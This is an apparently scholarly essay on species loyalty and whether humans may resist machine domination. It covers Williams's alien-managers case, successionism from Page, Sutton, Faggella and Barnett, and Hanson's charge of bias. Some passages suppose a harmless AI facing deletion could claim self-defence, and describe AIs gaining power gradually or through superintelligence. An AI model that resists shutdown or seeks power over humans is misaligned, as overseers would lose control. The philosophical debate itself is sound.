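Williams expects that humans would split into collaborators and resisters, and that the resisters would organise under a banner such as "Defend humanity". He compares them to an ethnic group, such as the Basques, that resists a larger group's attempt to dominate or assimilate it. "Basque" is not an ethical concept, and Williams says the story doesn't make "human being" one either. The ethical concept is loyalty to one's people or, in the alien case, to one's species. He thinks people already have this concept, and that it explains why they send help to the burning building without first checking the occupants for rationality. He also notes that the two cases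 differ greatly in that ethnic groups can merge through intermarriage, whereas humans and aliens could not.

Williams acknowledges that ethnic movements often involve coercive rhetoric, lies about how groups differ, and violence. He says that some of these objections apply to how people now express their loyalty to the species, and that critics of speciesism are often right about particular ways of treating animals.

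He also observes that most critically minded people oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He doesn't try to explain this, but Pettit's account of domination suggests that loyalty helps the weak resist a master and helps the strong remain masters. Humans dominate the other animals but would be subordinate to the alien managers, so "Stand up for human beings" would be a reasonable slogan under alien rule but a strange one for defending the slaughter of animals. Whether it is a reasonable slogan against AI may depend on when people say it. Humans are the dominant group while they can still switch the machines off, and if AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, the slogan would deserve some of the suspicion directed at loyalty in other dominant groups.

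The collaborators would also need arguments that humans could understand, but these need not be peculiar to humans, just as a Basque who favours assimilation need not argue from Basque culture. They would appeal to principles they shared with the aliens. Those principles might recommend only that the two species keep their distance. But if the species had to live together, and the aliens had learned that tolerating human prejudices leads to injustice, Williams says the collaborators would have to agree to give the prejudices up.

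Williams then supposes that the aliens conclude, after a fair and well-informed study, that humans are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until someone removes them. A collaborator who balked at this could not be sure that her reluctance wasn't just another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

### Singer's and Savulescu's answers

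In the reply that Grau quotes, Singer calls it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could find no alternative to removing humanity. But if there really were no alternative, he would reject the instinct to side with his species, as he rejects other tribal instincts, and say, "I'm on the side that does what is right." The economist Robin Hanson similarly accuses people who favour humans over AI of in-group bias. A human coalition could rely on someone like Singer only as long as its cause was just, though that might be a good reason to include him.

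Savulescu tries to justify resistance by arguing that even if morality required a person to die for a better world, self-interest might give that person most reason to refuse, as it might give a soldier reason to desert. Grau objects that this doesn't answer Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be *morally* justified. Self-interest also wouldn't help a coalition much, because my interest in staying alive gives me no reason to take risks for a stranger and a good reason to accept a private offer of safety.

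Savulescu also thinks that moral status rises with a being's capacities. He accepts that on this view cleverer people have a stronger right to live, and that humans might have reason to create vastly superior beings instead of continuing the human line. A machine that became a person and far surpassed humans in the relevant capacities would have a higher moral status than humans. So Williams's suspicion about collaborators fits at least one personist fairly well.

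Williams's argument doesn't apply to every personist. A personist can believe that every self-aware being has a right not to have its character altered without its consent, however good the results. She would resist the managers, as well as humans who tried to do the same to aliens. Williams reaches his conclusion by assuming that the shared principles put stability and justice, as the aliens understand them, above any such right. A utilitarian might accept that assumption, but a Kantian probably wouldn't. Someone who shares Pettit's view of domination could also object to the managers simply because nobody can stop them.

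People can therefore have a principled reason to resist without being loyal to their species. Loyalty makes more difference if most people consent. If three quarters of humanity signed up to have their peculiarities removed, a believer in rights would have no complaint on their behalf, but a loyalist might still think they were giving up something worth keeping.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued for preserving human nature, and *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) compares his view with Williams's. Cohen thought it reasonable to prefer a valuable thing that exists to a better replacement. A family might keep its rickety dining table, for example, because of the conversations it has had there. For the same reason, he wouldn't want genetic engineers to eliminate all of humanity's bad features, partly because they belong to the package that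 people cherish. But Cohen allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh this preference, and an end to war might well be large enough.

### Species, race and the everyday concept of the human

In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, his response to the American philosopher Shelly Kagan, Singer repeats that bias in favour of one's own species parallels, in important respects, the biases behind racism and sexism. Savulescu disputes the difference Williams saw between racism and favouring humans. He says racists could treat "he's white" as a basic reason and offer no rationalisation, and people who favour humans could offer bad rationalisations, such as that humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have mostly worked in real life, and never said they had to work that way. This is a fair reading of Williams, but a racist who treated race as a basic reason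 would still be wrong, and Williams's observation about how racists usually argue doesn't explain why.

Savulescu's other main charge is that species membership is arbitrary. Being human, he says, just means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed with other humans, and neither matters morally. Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) says that supporters of human genetic enhancement tend to agree that species membership is morally irrelevant.

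To show this, Savulescu asks us to suppose that half of all humans turn out to be made of silicon instead of carbon. Most of us probably wouldn't be very bothered. A man who learned that his wife of thirty years was made of silicon would be astonished, but he would hardly conclude that he had never been married to a human being. Savulescu infers that species membership can't be what people care about.

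Grau instead concludes that the example shows only that the biological category of human carries no moral weight. He thinks the silicon people would still be human in the everyday, value-laden sense, which is much older than genetics and is the one Williams needs. Grau takes this point from philosophers such as Cora Diamond and Raimond Gaita.

Singer and the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan argue that anyone who justifies treating animals worse because they can't speak should be prepared to treat people with severe brain damage the same way. Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, thinks this misrepresents how the idea of a human being works in people's lives. One of her examples is that people don't eat their dead, a custom that mental capacities can't explain because a corpse has none.

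Savulescu had claimed that people don't value human life as such, citing doctors who disconnect the feeding tubes of permanently unconscious patients. Grau uses Diamond's example against him, and he could have added that the families of those patients usually hold a funeral. The American philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Grau quotes, admits that such customs are hard to justify on a view like his own, which is only about individuals, but he wonders whether people should give up the customs rather than the view.

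The everyday concept gives Williams a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but if silicon neighbours count as human, we can no longer use a blood test to decide who belongs to the coalition. A machine would fall outside the concept because of how it lives, or because it doesn't live at all, rather than because of what it is made of. Grau claims only that being human is one legitimate moral consideration among others, and he doesn't say how much it counts for. He allows that a non-human animal might sometimes have a moral status as high as a human's, or higher.

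In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) accepts that some relationships give people special reasons to help each other, and asks whether belonging to the same species is one of them. The relation between parent and child clearly matters in this way, while merely both being animals doesn't. Favouring members of one's own race is generally thought pernicious, and McMahan considers species membership close to race membership because both are purely biological. It isn't a close personal tie, and it doesn't consist in shared values, since some humans with severe cognitive impairments can't share them.

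Williams supervised McMahan's doctorate. McMahan, a vegetarian, assumed for years that his teacher must have good arguments for eating meat, and only found out what they were after Williams's death. In *Bernard Williams*, McMahan calls the essay a profound disappointment. He argues that a father has more reason to rescue his own child than a stranger's, but equally strong reason not to kill either. Likewise, belonging to the same species might be a reason to protect a human before an animal with similar mental capacities, but it wouldn't make harming the animal any more acceptable.

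This is a serious objection if Williams meant to defend slaughterhouses. A coalition against machine domination could accept the objection, since such a coalition mainly asks people to protect one another. If resistance also meant harming machines capable of being harmed, members would need a further justification, such as self-defence.

### Kagan's modal persons

Kagan, whose view McMahan sets out in *On 'Modal Personism'*, tries to explain why most people give humans a special status, without relying on species membership itself. A typical human is a person, which for Kagan means someone self-conscious and at least minimally rational. A woman who has had severe brain damage since birth may not be a person in this sense, but she could have been one if her brain had developed normally, whereas a dog with similar mental abilities could not. Kagan thinks this unrealised possibility gives the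 woman a somewhat higher moral status than the dog. He calls her a modal person because philosophers use "modal" to describe what is or was possible.

McMahan finds it odd that Kagan's definition covers only those who have lost the chance to become persons. It includes a baby born without most of its brain but leaves out a healthy newborn. Kagan can reply that the healthy baby's greater mental capacities make up for this. If he widens the definition to include anyone who could still become a person, a late foetus might count for more than a severely impaired adult. Some dogs might qualify too. McMahan imagines a gene treatment that makes a dog's brain grow until, after several years, the dog is a person.

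The same reasoning would apply to a simple AI model if further training could turn it into a person. But even if Kagan could answer these objections, modal personism would give little support to a coalition against machines. His view explains why an impaired human might matter more than a dog, but it gives humans no reason to side with one another against a machine that is itself a person.

### Partiality with a limit

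Pugh and colleagues do consider how humans may choose between human and non-human persons. Savulescu is one of the three, which makes their search for something worth keeping in Williams's view notable. They imagine another burning building, with time to rescue only one of two occupants. In one version, the occupants are a permanently unconscious human and a benevolent extraterrestrial who is a person in every respect. Pugh and colleagues think the rescuer must save the extraterrestrial. In the other version, both occupants are persons but only one is human, and they find it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human.

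They appeal to shared history to explain why this isn't like favouring one's own race. Humans developed language, reasoning and the other capacities of persons over a long biological and cultural history, and only humans took part in it. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), the same three philosophers draw on Thomas Hurka's defence of partiality toward one's own nation. For Hurka, such partiality requires a shared history that has produced something good. A man would have no special reason to favour a perfect clone of his wife, because he has no history with the clone. Two former SS soldiers share a history, but it is evil, so it can't justify their loyalty to each other.

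It isn't obvious that humanity passes Hurka's test. Its shared history includes vaccines and the abolition of slavery, but also the slave trade and the SS. The test might be easier to pass if it required only that humans have produced a great deal of good, rather than more good than evil. Pugh and colleagues also note that philosophers who share their general approach to partiality, such as John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, doubt that it can cover humanity as a whole.

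Even if shared humanity gives people reasons to favour one another, those reasons are weak. According to common sense, a man may save his drowning brother instead of two strangers. Pugh and colleagues rank partiality for humanity below the duties owed to every person, so a rescuer would presumably have to save two extraterrestrials instead of one human. Such partiality could break a tie in favour of humans, but it could hardly justify the sacrifices that people might have to make in a struggle against machines.

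### Permission and duty

Williams concludes that loyalty to the species is a coherent ethical idea and that there is nothing to loathe in it. This does not make it a duty. If a Basque woman moves to Madrid and raises her children in Spanish, her cousins may be sad, but few people would say she has wronged them. Similarly, humans may stand up for their species, but someone who prefers the managers does no wrong merely by preferring them. Betraying resisters who had trusted her would be wrong, but it would be wrong whatever their species.

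Williams's theory of reasons makes a universal duty even harder to defend. As Grau explains it, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. Savulescu objects that, on this theory, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to. Grau replies that Williams counts loyalties, projects and emotional habits as motives, along with desires, and that reflection and imagination can lead people to care about new things.

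Many people who have never thought about their species might therefore discover some loyalty to it once the managers arrived, like the Asian-American student who went to the protest meeting after a hate incident. But if someone reflected carefully and still felt nothing for humanity, Williams would have to say that loyalty gave her no reason to defend it. Premise 2 is then true of many humans, perhaps most, but not of people simply because they are human. Grau points out that if some reasons don't depend on people's motives, a reason to care about humanity could be one of them, but neither he nor Savulescu shows that such a reason exists. A duty to join the coalition might instead come from fairness, if other people were already taking risks for everyone's sake.

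Humans can't expect machines to share any reasons they have because of their relation to one another. McMahan makes this point about Martians, who would have no such tie to humans. The coalition could appeal to "our common humanity" to recruit members, but would need a different argument if it had to plead with the machines.

### Machines are not aliens

The alien story requires visitors whose point of view humans could respect. If AI systems have no experiences and no interests, humans can't be prejudiced against them, and resisting them would not be speciesist. The charge of speciesism matters only if machines are, or might become, beings whose treatment counts morally, and nobody knows whether that is so.

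If AI systems do count, their origins make them less foreign than Williams's aliens, who want to remove human peculiarities. AI systems trained on human writing have absorbed many of those peculiarities, including some of the prejudices. Loyalty like that of the Basques is to a language and a way of life, and a chatbot can write better Basque than many people of Basque descent. Loyalty to human culture might therefore extend to some machines, even though loyalty to the biological species could not.

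The account based on shared history has a similar problem. AI systems took no part in the history that produced human reason, though they have learned from its written record. But history continues, and if AI systems worked alongside scientists, teachers and nurses for the next hundred years, they would have some share in whatever good came of it, and the case for preferring humans to them would weaken.

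Williams imagines human collaborators looking for principles that humans and aliens could both accept. Collaborators would also find this easier with machines. An AI system learned its moral vocabulary from human books, so it could defend its rule by quoting Mill or the Gospels, and the resisters could not dismiss its arguments as alien. But a ruler can know a people's language and literature without being one of them. British officials in India studied Persian and Hindustani, but Indians still had good reason to want them gone, because the officials did not answer to them. People could object to a machine's rule for the same reason, without appealing to its species.

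## Humans who decline to side with humanity

Williams suspected that personists might end up collaborating with well-meaning alien rulers. Some people already decline to side with humanity against machines. *Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. *Alignment and succession*, a 2026 essay against the view, credits the AI researcher Andrew Critch with the name.

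The best-known quarrel over siding with humanity took place at a birthday party, where Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, then friends, argued about whether intelligent machines threatened humanity. Page called Musk a "specieist" (usually spelled "speciesist") for preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future. Musk's reply, as quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), began "Well, yes, I am pro-human". IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* follows The New York Times in placing the party in 2015, but Walter Isaacson's book about Musk puts it in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*.

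Page reportedly expected humans to merge with machines, and expected many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best won. Someone could accept that prediction and still dread it. The word "specieist" adds the moral claim that favouring humans is a prejudice, but accounts of the evening give little of Page's reasoning.

In April 2026, Musk told a jury that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He was suing OpenAI for betraying its charitable mission, so he had a motive to present its founding as a defence of humanity. If his account is right, though, loyalty to the species led him to help start one of the companies that now build the most powerful AI. He also told the court that his brain-chip company, Neuralink, aims at "AI-human symbiosis", which sounds a lot like Page's merger.

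### Sutton's argument

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from reward, has given a fuller defence of succession than Page. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

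Sutton's argument assumes that humans will not form a coalition, so it can't show that forming one would be futile. His third step would fail if governments agreed to stop short of superintelligence and kept to the agreement. His last step is also open to doubt, since the smartest people don't run the world. But a superintelligence might be smarter than a president by a much wider margin than a physicist is.

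An inevitable succession could still be bad, but Sutton gives separate reasons for welcoming it. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks they should be proud to achieve this. He also asks Patel to take "the point of view of the universe", from which he sees four great stages: stars, planets, life and designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, but designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. He says people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers.

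Sutton seems to mean this phrase more literally than Singer did, so Williams's criticism applies better to him. A new stage in the history of the universe is not necessarily good, since even the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs began one.

Patel objected that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would be comfortable handing power to a generation of Nazis just because they were family. He suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to give, but he conceded that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying elsewhere that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist". But if succession has to be voluntary, people who don't want it may surely resist it.

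Sutton's other argument concerns how humans treat AIs. In *The future of AI*, he compares the politics of AI to the politics of people and says that both should avoid central control based on fear. He has also argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* This may be true, but freeing AI systems doesn't require letting them rule humans.

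### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to create a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that they would gladly let it decide the future of life. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella argued there that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is only sustaining it for now. He thinks that if AI could develop consciousness much further, and have experiences better than any human can imagine, people should let it.

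His guests disagreed about what should happen to humans. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans survived, reasoning that the human spirit would live on in AI systems that had learned from human writing.

Faggella's argument supports replacement only by a conscious AI, because an AI without experiences would not carry on what he wants preserved. The astronomer Martin Rees seems to accept a similar condition, judging by the title of his interview with Faggella, *Martin Rees: "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside"*. Faggella also discussed succession scenarios to avoid in an interview with Wright (2026). Someone waiting for a worthy successor therefore has good reason to resist an unworthy one, and could join a coalition against machine domination in the meantime.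 The other members would have to worry that he would someday decide the right machine had arrived, especially since nobody has a reliable test for consciousness.

*Alignment and succession* distinguishes the belief that AIs should steer society from the belief that a world in which only AIs have experiences could be better than this one. A person can hold the first belief without the second. She might want machines to rule because she trusts them more than politicians, and still be horrified by human extinction.

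The essay also uses a story about a forest to criticize the reasoning behind replacement. Someone who loves a forest lists what she likes about it, such as the greenness and the birds. An enthusiast then offers her plastic trees and drones that have more of everything on her list. She refuses, because her list was never complete. Faggella's word for what matters, "potentia", may also leave things out. A commenter replies that an improved forest need not be plastic, and could have giant redwoods with handholds for climbing and no mosquitoes. This is a fair answer to the story, which shows only that people should distrust replacements designed from a short list. Cohen's fondness for the family table is harder to answer, because he would still be fond of it even if a new table were better in every way.

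### Why the view might spread

Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, asks why people might adopt successionism whether or not it is true. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic but also want to think of themselves as good. Other people dread becoming obsolete or being on the wrong side of history. Successionism relieves these tensions by presenting humanity's replacement as an achievement. It also draws on respected ideas, such as opposition to racism and speciesism, and on the older hope that AIs will be humanity's children. Kulveit adds that AI systems can spread the idea too, since chatbots that claim to be conscious can win attention and resources from users.

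Kulveit illustrates this with quotations from prominent technologists, but he doesn't show how many people hold the view or why they adopted it. His explanation can also be wrong about individuals. In a thread on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, one participant thought the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, had held similar views well before they started it. A similar explanation could also account for loyalty to the species, since people like to hear that their own kind matters.

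Kulveit says he is setting aside whether the view is true, and he puts his objections in an appendix. One objection is that successionists defend the modest claim that some handover might someday be good, then act as if the handovers likely to happen by default would be good. Sutton's argument is open to this objection because his prediction that the most intelligent things will win gives no assurance about what they will be like.

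### Hanson's charge of bias

To accuse people who favour humans of bias, Robin Hanson doesn't need to show that succession would be good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. People worried about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they expect AIs to be likelier to kill people, overthrow governments and seize property, and likelier to have values that would make the future worthless.
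2. AIs are not in fact likelier to do these things or to have such values.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism toward one's own group.

Carlsmith accepts that people have this fear but denies that it is a fear of difference as such. If Bob likes murdering people, his neighbours may reasonably worry about him gaining power. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who warn most loudly about AI are generally happy to care about the welfare of AIs and don't mind that AI minds run on silicon.

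A survey of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gives Carlsmith some support. About 22 per cent of respondents agreed that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings, and 47 per cent disagreed. Among those who made AI risk a top priority, 37 per cent agreed and 30 per cent disagreed. Many of the people most worried about AI therefore seem to have little loyalty to humanity.

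Hanson's second premise is that AIs will be quite like humans, because companies will design them for jobs that humans do now, and because laws and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith replies that an AI trained to fit into the human economy need not share human values, just as a swindler can be an excellent bank clerk. It is also unclear whether laws protecting humans would still hold if AIs had most of the hard power.

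Hanson also argues that future humans will be less like us than people assume. Human values have changed enormously, and he thinks competition and economic change drove this more than reasoning did. After ten more generations, our descendants might seem as alien as any machine. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates, but argues that if our descendants were going to make a world we would find worthless even on reflection, we would have reason to worry more about them rather than less about AIs.

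Hanson might answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. But Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad to have their own values, and that beings devoted to maximising suffering would be too. He would rather ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad on reflection. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, and he would then have been glad that later values differed from his. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with the change in values.

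Carlsmith responds to Hanson's conclusion by arguing that ethics always involves drawing lines. People need some account of why they may eat apples but not babies, and own laptops but not slaves. Hanson's conclusion also wouldn't follow even if both his premises were true. A nervous flyer who overestimates the risk of a crash is mistaken, but she isn't prejudiced against aeroplanes. To show bias, Hanson would need evidence that people still fear AIs more than future humans after accepting that both are equally dangerous.

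Carlsmith accepts part of the criticism. He feels uneasy about trying to control the values of future people, and he thinks doing the same to AIs should prompt the same unease. Choosing to create one person rather than another isn't brainwashing, but he notes that current AI training doesn't much resemble creating a mind from scratch, so it raises more serious worries about brainwashing. A reader's *1-page outline of Carlsmith’s otherness and control series* adds that the arguments for seizing control of the future extend even to law-abiding and fairly joyful successors. Anyone who would stop such beings simply because they have different values is using a justification that Stalin could have used.

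A commenter on Carlsmith's essay points to another of Hanson's claims, that AIs won't form a single side. Clever people could in principle gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they don't think of themselves as a group. If AIs are similarly divided, a human coalition against machines might turn away useful allies, and might even give the AIs a common cause they would otherwise lack. Another commenter replies that unless many AIs are reliably on the side of humans, the result could look much the same to us as a united attack.

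### Loyalty to the living

People who want to side with humans must still decide which humans they mean. In a LessWrong thread on the essay *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, distinguished people alive today from the human species, which includes their potential descendants, and said he feels much more loyalty to the living. If he extended his coalition to beings who don't exist yet, he would see no advantage in choosing future humans over future AIs, who will probably be more powerful.

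Loyalty to people alive today and loyalty to the human species usually lead to the same choices, since an AI that killed everyone would also end the species. The two conflict when AI would greatly benefit people alive today at some risk to the species. Barnett expects advanced AI to speed up medicine and perhaps cure ageing.

Suppose that pausing AI for ten years would reduce the chance of AI killing everyone from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. With eight billion people alive, the pause would save 400 million lives on average. But roughly 60 million people die each year, so if AI would have prevented all those deaths, the pause would result in 600 million deaths. Someone who counted only people now alive would oppose the pause, whereas someone loyal to the species would probably support it. If AI would have prevented only half of those deaths, the pause would result in 300 million deaths, and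 even the first person should support it. Barnett says in *A reflection on the posts I have written* that a decade's delay could contribute to around a billion premature deaths, which is more than the total number of deaths in a decade at the present rate.

The gamble can look even more attractive to a single person. Imagine a woman who expects to live 40 more years, or 1,000 if advanced AI goes well. A 4 per cent chance of 1,000 years is worth 40 years on average, so accepting any risk of death below 96 per cent would raise her life expectancy. Barnett defends a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom whose simplest model gives the same figure, but he points out that Bostrom doesn't recommend taking such a risk. Bostrom goes on to consider that extra years may be worth less and less, and that medicine may improve without AI, both of which can favour waiting longer. He also acknowledges that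 old and sick people gain most from developing AI quickly. An 85-year-old man and his granddaughter might therefore disagree about AI even if neither cared about the species.

Barnett objects that counting potential people makes the living almost irrelevant. If there could be 10<sup>23</sup> future people, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would be worth 100 billion lives, about twelve times the present population. Barnett calls this a ghastly moral stance. But loyalty to the species doesn't require counting potential people, and Williams didn't count them. Someone can want humanity to survive without wanting as many humans as possible, just as a Basque can want her language to survive without wanting it to have as many speakers as possible.

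Barnett also doubts that most people care much about the species. He points to falling birth rates and to a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But more participants did when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. Birth rates are weak evidence too, because people without children may still care a great deal whether other people's children survive.

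He says human extinction would be a devastating tragedy, though less bad than the end of all civilisation if AIs carried on. He admits that his case for faster AI depends largely on the risk being low. But he doesn't mind a peaceful transfer of power, in which AIs gain legal rights and then gradually acquire wealth and influence through trade. He compares humans to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who might have held on to power for longer by blocking the industrial revolution. Many did well out of it as individuals, and some became industrialists.

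A commenter replies that this is surrender in advance, and asks whether he can have all of Barnett's possessions, since Barnett could always learn to value his happiness. He also points out that people who include AIs in their moral circle have no guarantee that AIs will include them. The comparison with aristocrats is also incomplete because a duke who lost his estate could still become a citizen, with the same vote as his former tenants. On Pettit's account of domination, that equal standing matters more than whether the transfer was peaceful. Humans who sold their power to AIs through a series of fair bargains would still be dominated if they ended up unable to check the AIs.

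### Resisting without taking sides

People can object to machine domination without favouring humans. The simplest ground is self-defence. Someone whom a machine is about to kill or enslave may fight back, and a Martian could claim the same right against a human attacker.

Consent is another impartial ground for opposing succession. Kulveit argues that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. A person who would happily step aside for a machine can't consent to it on her neighbour's behalf. Sutton agrees that change should be voluntary, which commits him to a similar view.

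Resisters can also appeal to everyone's interests. A hostile takeover would ruin the plans and friendships of eight billion people and harm their children. A commenter on Barnett's *A reflection on the posts I have written* thinks it is worse to thwart goals people already have than those of merely possible beings. Some utilitarians would disagree and count the happiness of new machines as much as that of the people they replaced. Another commenter compares such reasoning to defending genocide because the replacements are superior, and takes this as a reason to reject pure utilitarianism.

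*Alignment and succession* proposes "territoriality", the principle that people may protect themselves and their own slice of the universe without first proving that they are the best possible use of it. A commenter asks why AIs shouldn't claim the whole universe on the same basis. The answer is that everyone can have a right to their own share, but they can't all have a right to everything. The commenter also notes that AIs could displace humans gradually without violating anyone's property rights. Self-defence is little help against that, because nobody is attacking and each seller consents to the sale. The objection to having a master still applies, and it is also impartial, because it covers human and AI masters alike.

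### If machines have interests too

If machines have interests, an impartial principle protects them as well as humans. A person could still shut down a machine that was attacking her, but destroying a harmless one because it might become dangerous would be much harder to justify. A harmless machine that faced deletion might have its own claim to self-defence.

Appeals to consent create problems for both sides. No AI system agreed to be created as a servant. Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, considers AIs that are made to want to serve and have no contrary desires. A company that trained such an AI could say that the AI consents, but the company would have produced that consent. Anyone who finds such consent inadequate should be equally suspicious if most humans came to welcome machine rule after years of conversation with very persuasive machines.

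The appeal to interests is the least reliable of these grounds for humans, because a company can run as many copies of an AI model as its computers allow. If each copy had interests that counted as much as a person's, machines could soon outnumber humans, and the sum of interests might favour letting them take over. Self-defence and consent don't depend on numbers in the same way, since a million people may not kill an innocent man for his land, however much they would all enjoy it.

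Someone who opposes domination impartially must also oppose human domination of machines that have interests. Barnett suggests giving AIs legal rights and restraining any human or AI who threatens violence. This could work if neither side could overpower the other. But if a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to restrain it, as Sparrow assumes, people would have to choose between keeping it under their control while they still could and accepting it as a master.

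People could avoid having to choose between humans and a machine with its own interests by not building the machine. A machine that nobody builds has no interests to sacrifice, while the people who would have to live under it already exist. That is an impartial reason to stop, or at least to wait, and a successionist who cares about consent should take it seriously. Once the machine exists, though, an impartial person would have to weigh its claims against those of humans, and might sometimes have to take its side.

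## Whether an identity shared by all humans needs an outsider

According to Premise 3, shared humanity can move people to stand by one another. Some philosophers doubt this because they think humanity is too large to inspire much loyalty. Others think every group needs outsiders, which humanity has so far lacked. If groups do need outsiders, AI might make human unity possible for the first time, as Reagan hoped an alien threat would.

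### Rorty on who counts as "one of us"

The American philosopher Richard Rorty argued in *Contingency, Irony, and Solidarity* (1989) that solidarity is strongest when "us" means "something smaller and more local than the human race", a line that *Solidarity with the Non/Human* quotes. His examples were the Danes and Italians who hid Jewish neighbours from the Nazis. He guessed that they might sometimes have explained the risks they took by saying that a neighbour was a fellow human being, but that more often they would have said that she came from Milan too, belonged to the same union, or also had small children.

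His explanation is that "us" usually implies a "them", who are usually other humans. Calling someone a fellow human, unlike calling her a fellow Milanese, doesn't set her apart from anyone she is likely to meet.

Rorty also denied, much as Hull did, that humans share an essence, and described solidarity as "made rather than found". He still wanted people to keep extending "us" to those they had thought of as "them", especially by noticing that others suffer pain and humiliation too. He thought American liberals would do more for young Black people in the cities if they thought of them as fellow Americans rather than as fellow humans.

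An organiser who took this advice would recruit nurses through their unions and Catholics through their parishes, and would seldom mention humanity. But Rorty saw no natural limit to who can count as "us". He rejected the idea that moral obligation ends at a sharp line between a person and a dog, or a person and "one of Asimov's robots". *Solidarity with the Non/Human* treats this as a welcome opening for solidarity with other beings. It is also a risk for a human coalition, because a nurse who has worked nights beside an AI system for years may think of it as one of the team and feel little for a stranger on another continent. Rorty would have less reason to include the system if it can't feel pain or humiliation, but the nurse may not ask whether it can.

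Sabet (2021), in *Universal Solidarity and the Particular*, argues that a universal identity need not be thin. People who love someone want to understand what makes that person different. She thinks a warm attachment to all of humanity would make people attentive to one another's differences, whereas the abstract principle that everyone has equal worth can blur them. But people who love each other usually know each other, and nobody can know eight billion people. Sabet admits that such an identity will not be easy to cultivate.

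### What the rescuers said about their motives

In *Richard Rorty and the Righteous Among the Nations*, the political theorist Norman Geras (1995) compared Rorty's guess about the rescuers with the research on them and with their own words. He reports that the research was inconclusive on many points, but that there was a consensus against Rorty's guess. Many rescuers said they had helped Jews because Jews were human beings.

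Green Left's *Politics in a land of discourse*, a review of Geras's book on Rorty, presents Rorty as ruling out common humanity as a real motive because he thinks there is no common human nature. That would be a bad argument, because people often act on beliefs about things that don't exist, as Greek sailors did when they sacrificed to Poseidon. Even if Hull is right about species, the thought of a common humanity could still have moved the rescuers.

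Rorty's guess fits the case of Giorgio Perlasca, an Italian, particularly badly. When Spain's envoy left Budapest in late 1944, Perlasca stayed and posed as the Spanish consul to shelter several thousand Hungarian Jews. He shared neither their nationality nor their religion. He did have a parochial reason ready for Hungarian officials, that Spain offered citizenship to Jews of Spanish descent. But few of the people he sheltered had Spanish ancestors, so this was mostly a cover story.

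The findings of the larger studies are more mixed. Kristen Monroe concluded in *The Heart of Altruism* (1996) that all altruists see themselves as "bound to all mankind through a common humanity". Samuel and Pearl Oliner did not find this in *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), for which they interviewed 406 rescuers, 126 non-rescuers and 150 survivors, according to First Things' *Remembering the Rescuers*. They classified about half of the rescuers as acting from a sense of duty to a group they respected, such as a church or the resistance. Over a third acted mainly out of feeling for the person in danger, and only about a tenth mainly on principle.

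These figures give little support to Rorty either, because the Jews seldom belonged to the group whose standards the rescuer followed. Suppose a pastor tells his congregation that all people are God's children, and a parishioner then hides a stranger in her attic. She is both obeying her church and acting on an idea of common humanity.

Rescuers' testimony is limited evidence of their motives, because most told their stories to researchers decades later, and people can be wrong about why they acted even the next day. The forum post *Research* points out that much of the evidence also comes from the award programme of Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial. Yad Vashem honours only people who risked their lives "without any ulterior motives", so a farmer who hid a family for rent would not qualify. This rule matters less to the dispute with Rorty than it might seem, because it does not exclude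 people who acted out of affection for a friend or colleague.

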